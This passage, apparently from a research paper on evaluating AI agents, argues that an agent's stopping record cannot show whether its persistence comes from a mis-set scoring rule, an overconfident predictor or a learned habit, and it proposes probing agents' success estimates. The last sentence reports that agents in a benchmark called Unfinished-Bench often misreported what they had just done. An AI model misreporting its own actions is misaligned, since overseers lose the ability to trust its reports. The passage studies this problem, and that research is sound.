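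A complete record of when an agent stops would not show which scoring rule it uses, or whether it uses one. Suppose two agents each keep trying while the expected gain from another attempt is more than the penalty for making it, which is 0.1. One correctly estimates its chance of success at 0.02 and values finishing at 10. The other values finishing at 1 but greatly overestimates its chance of success at 0.2. Both expect to gain 0.2, so both continue, and both would stop if the experimenter raised the penalty to 0.2. The first agent has a scoring error if its designers value finishing at 1, while the second has a faulty predictor. A third agent might have learned to continue whenever a task is unfinished, without using a score. Measures of goal-directedness can show that a path looks purposeful, but they can't show which of these agents produced it.

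An experimenter could try to separate the first two by finding out how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed, for instance by asking it before each attempt. She could then change the evidence while holding the reward and cost fixed, and see whether the agent's estimate and behaviour change together. She would need to check the agent's answers against its actual success rate, since agents in Unfinished-Bench often misreported even what they had just done.
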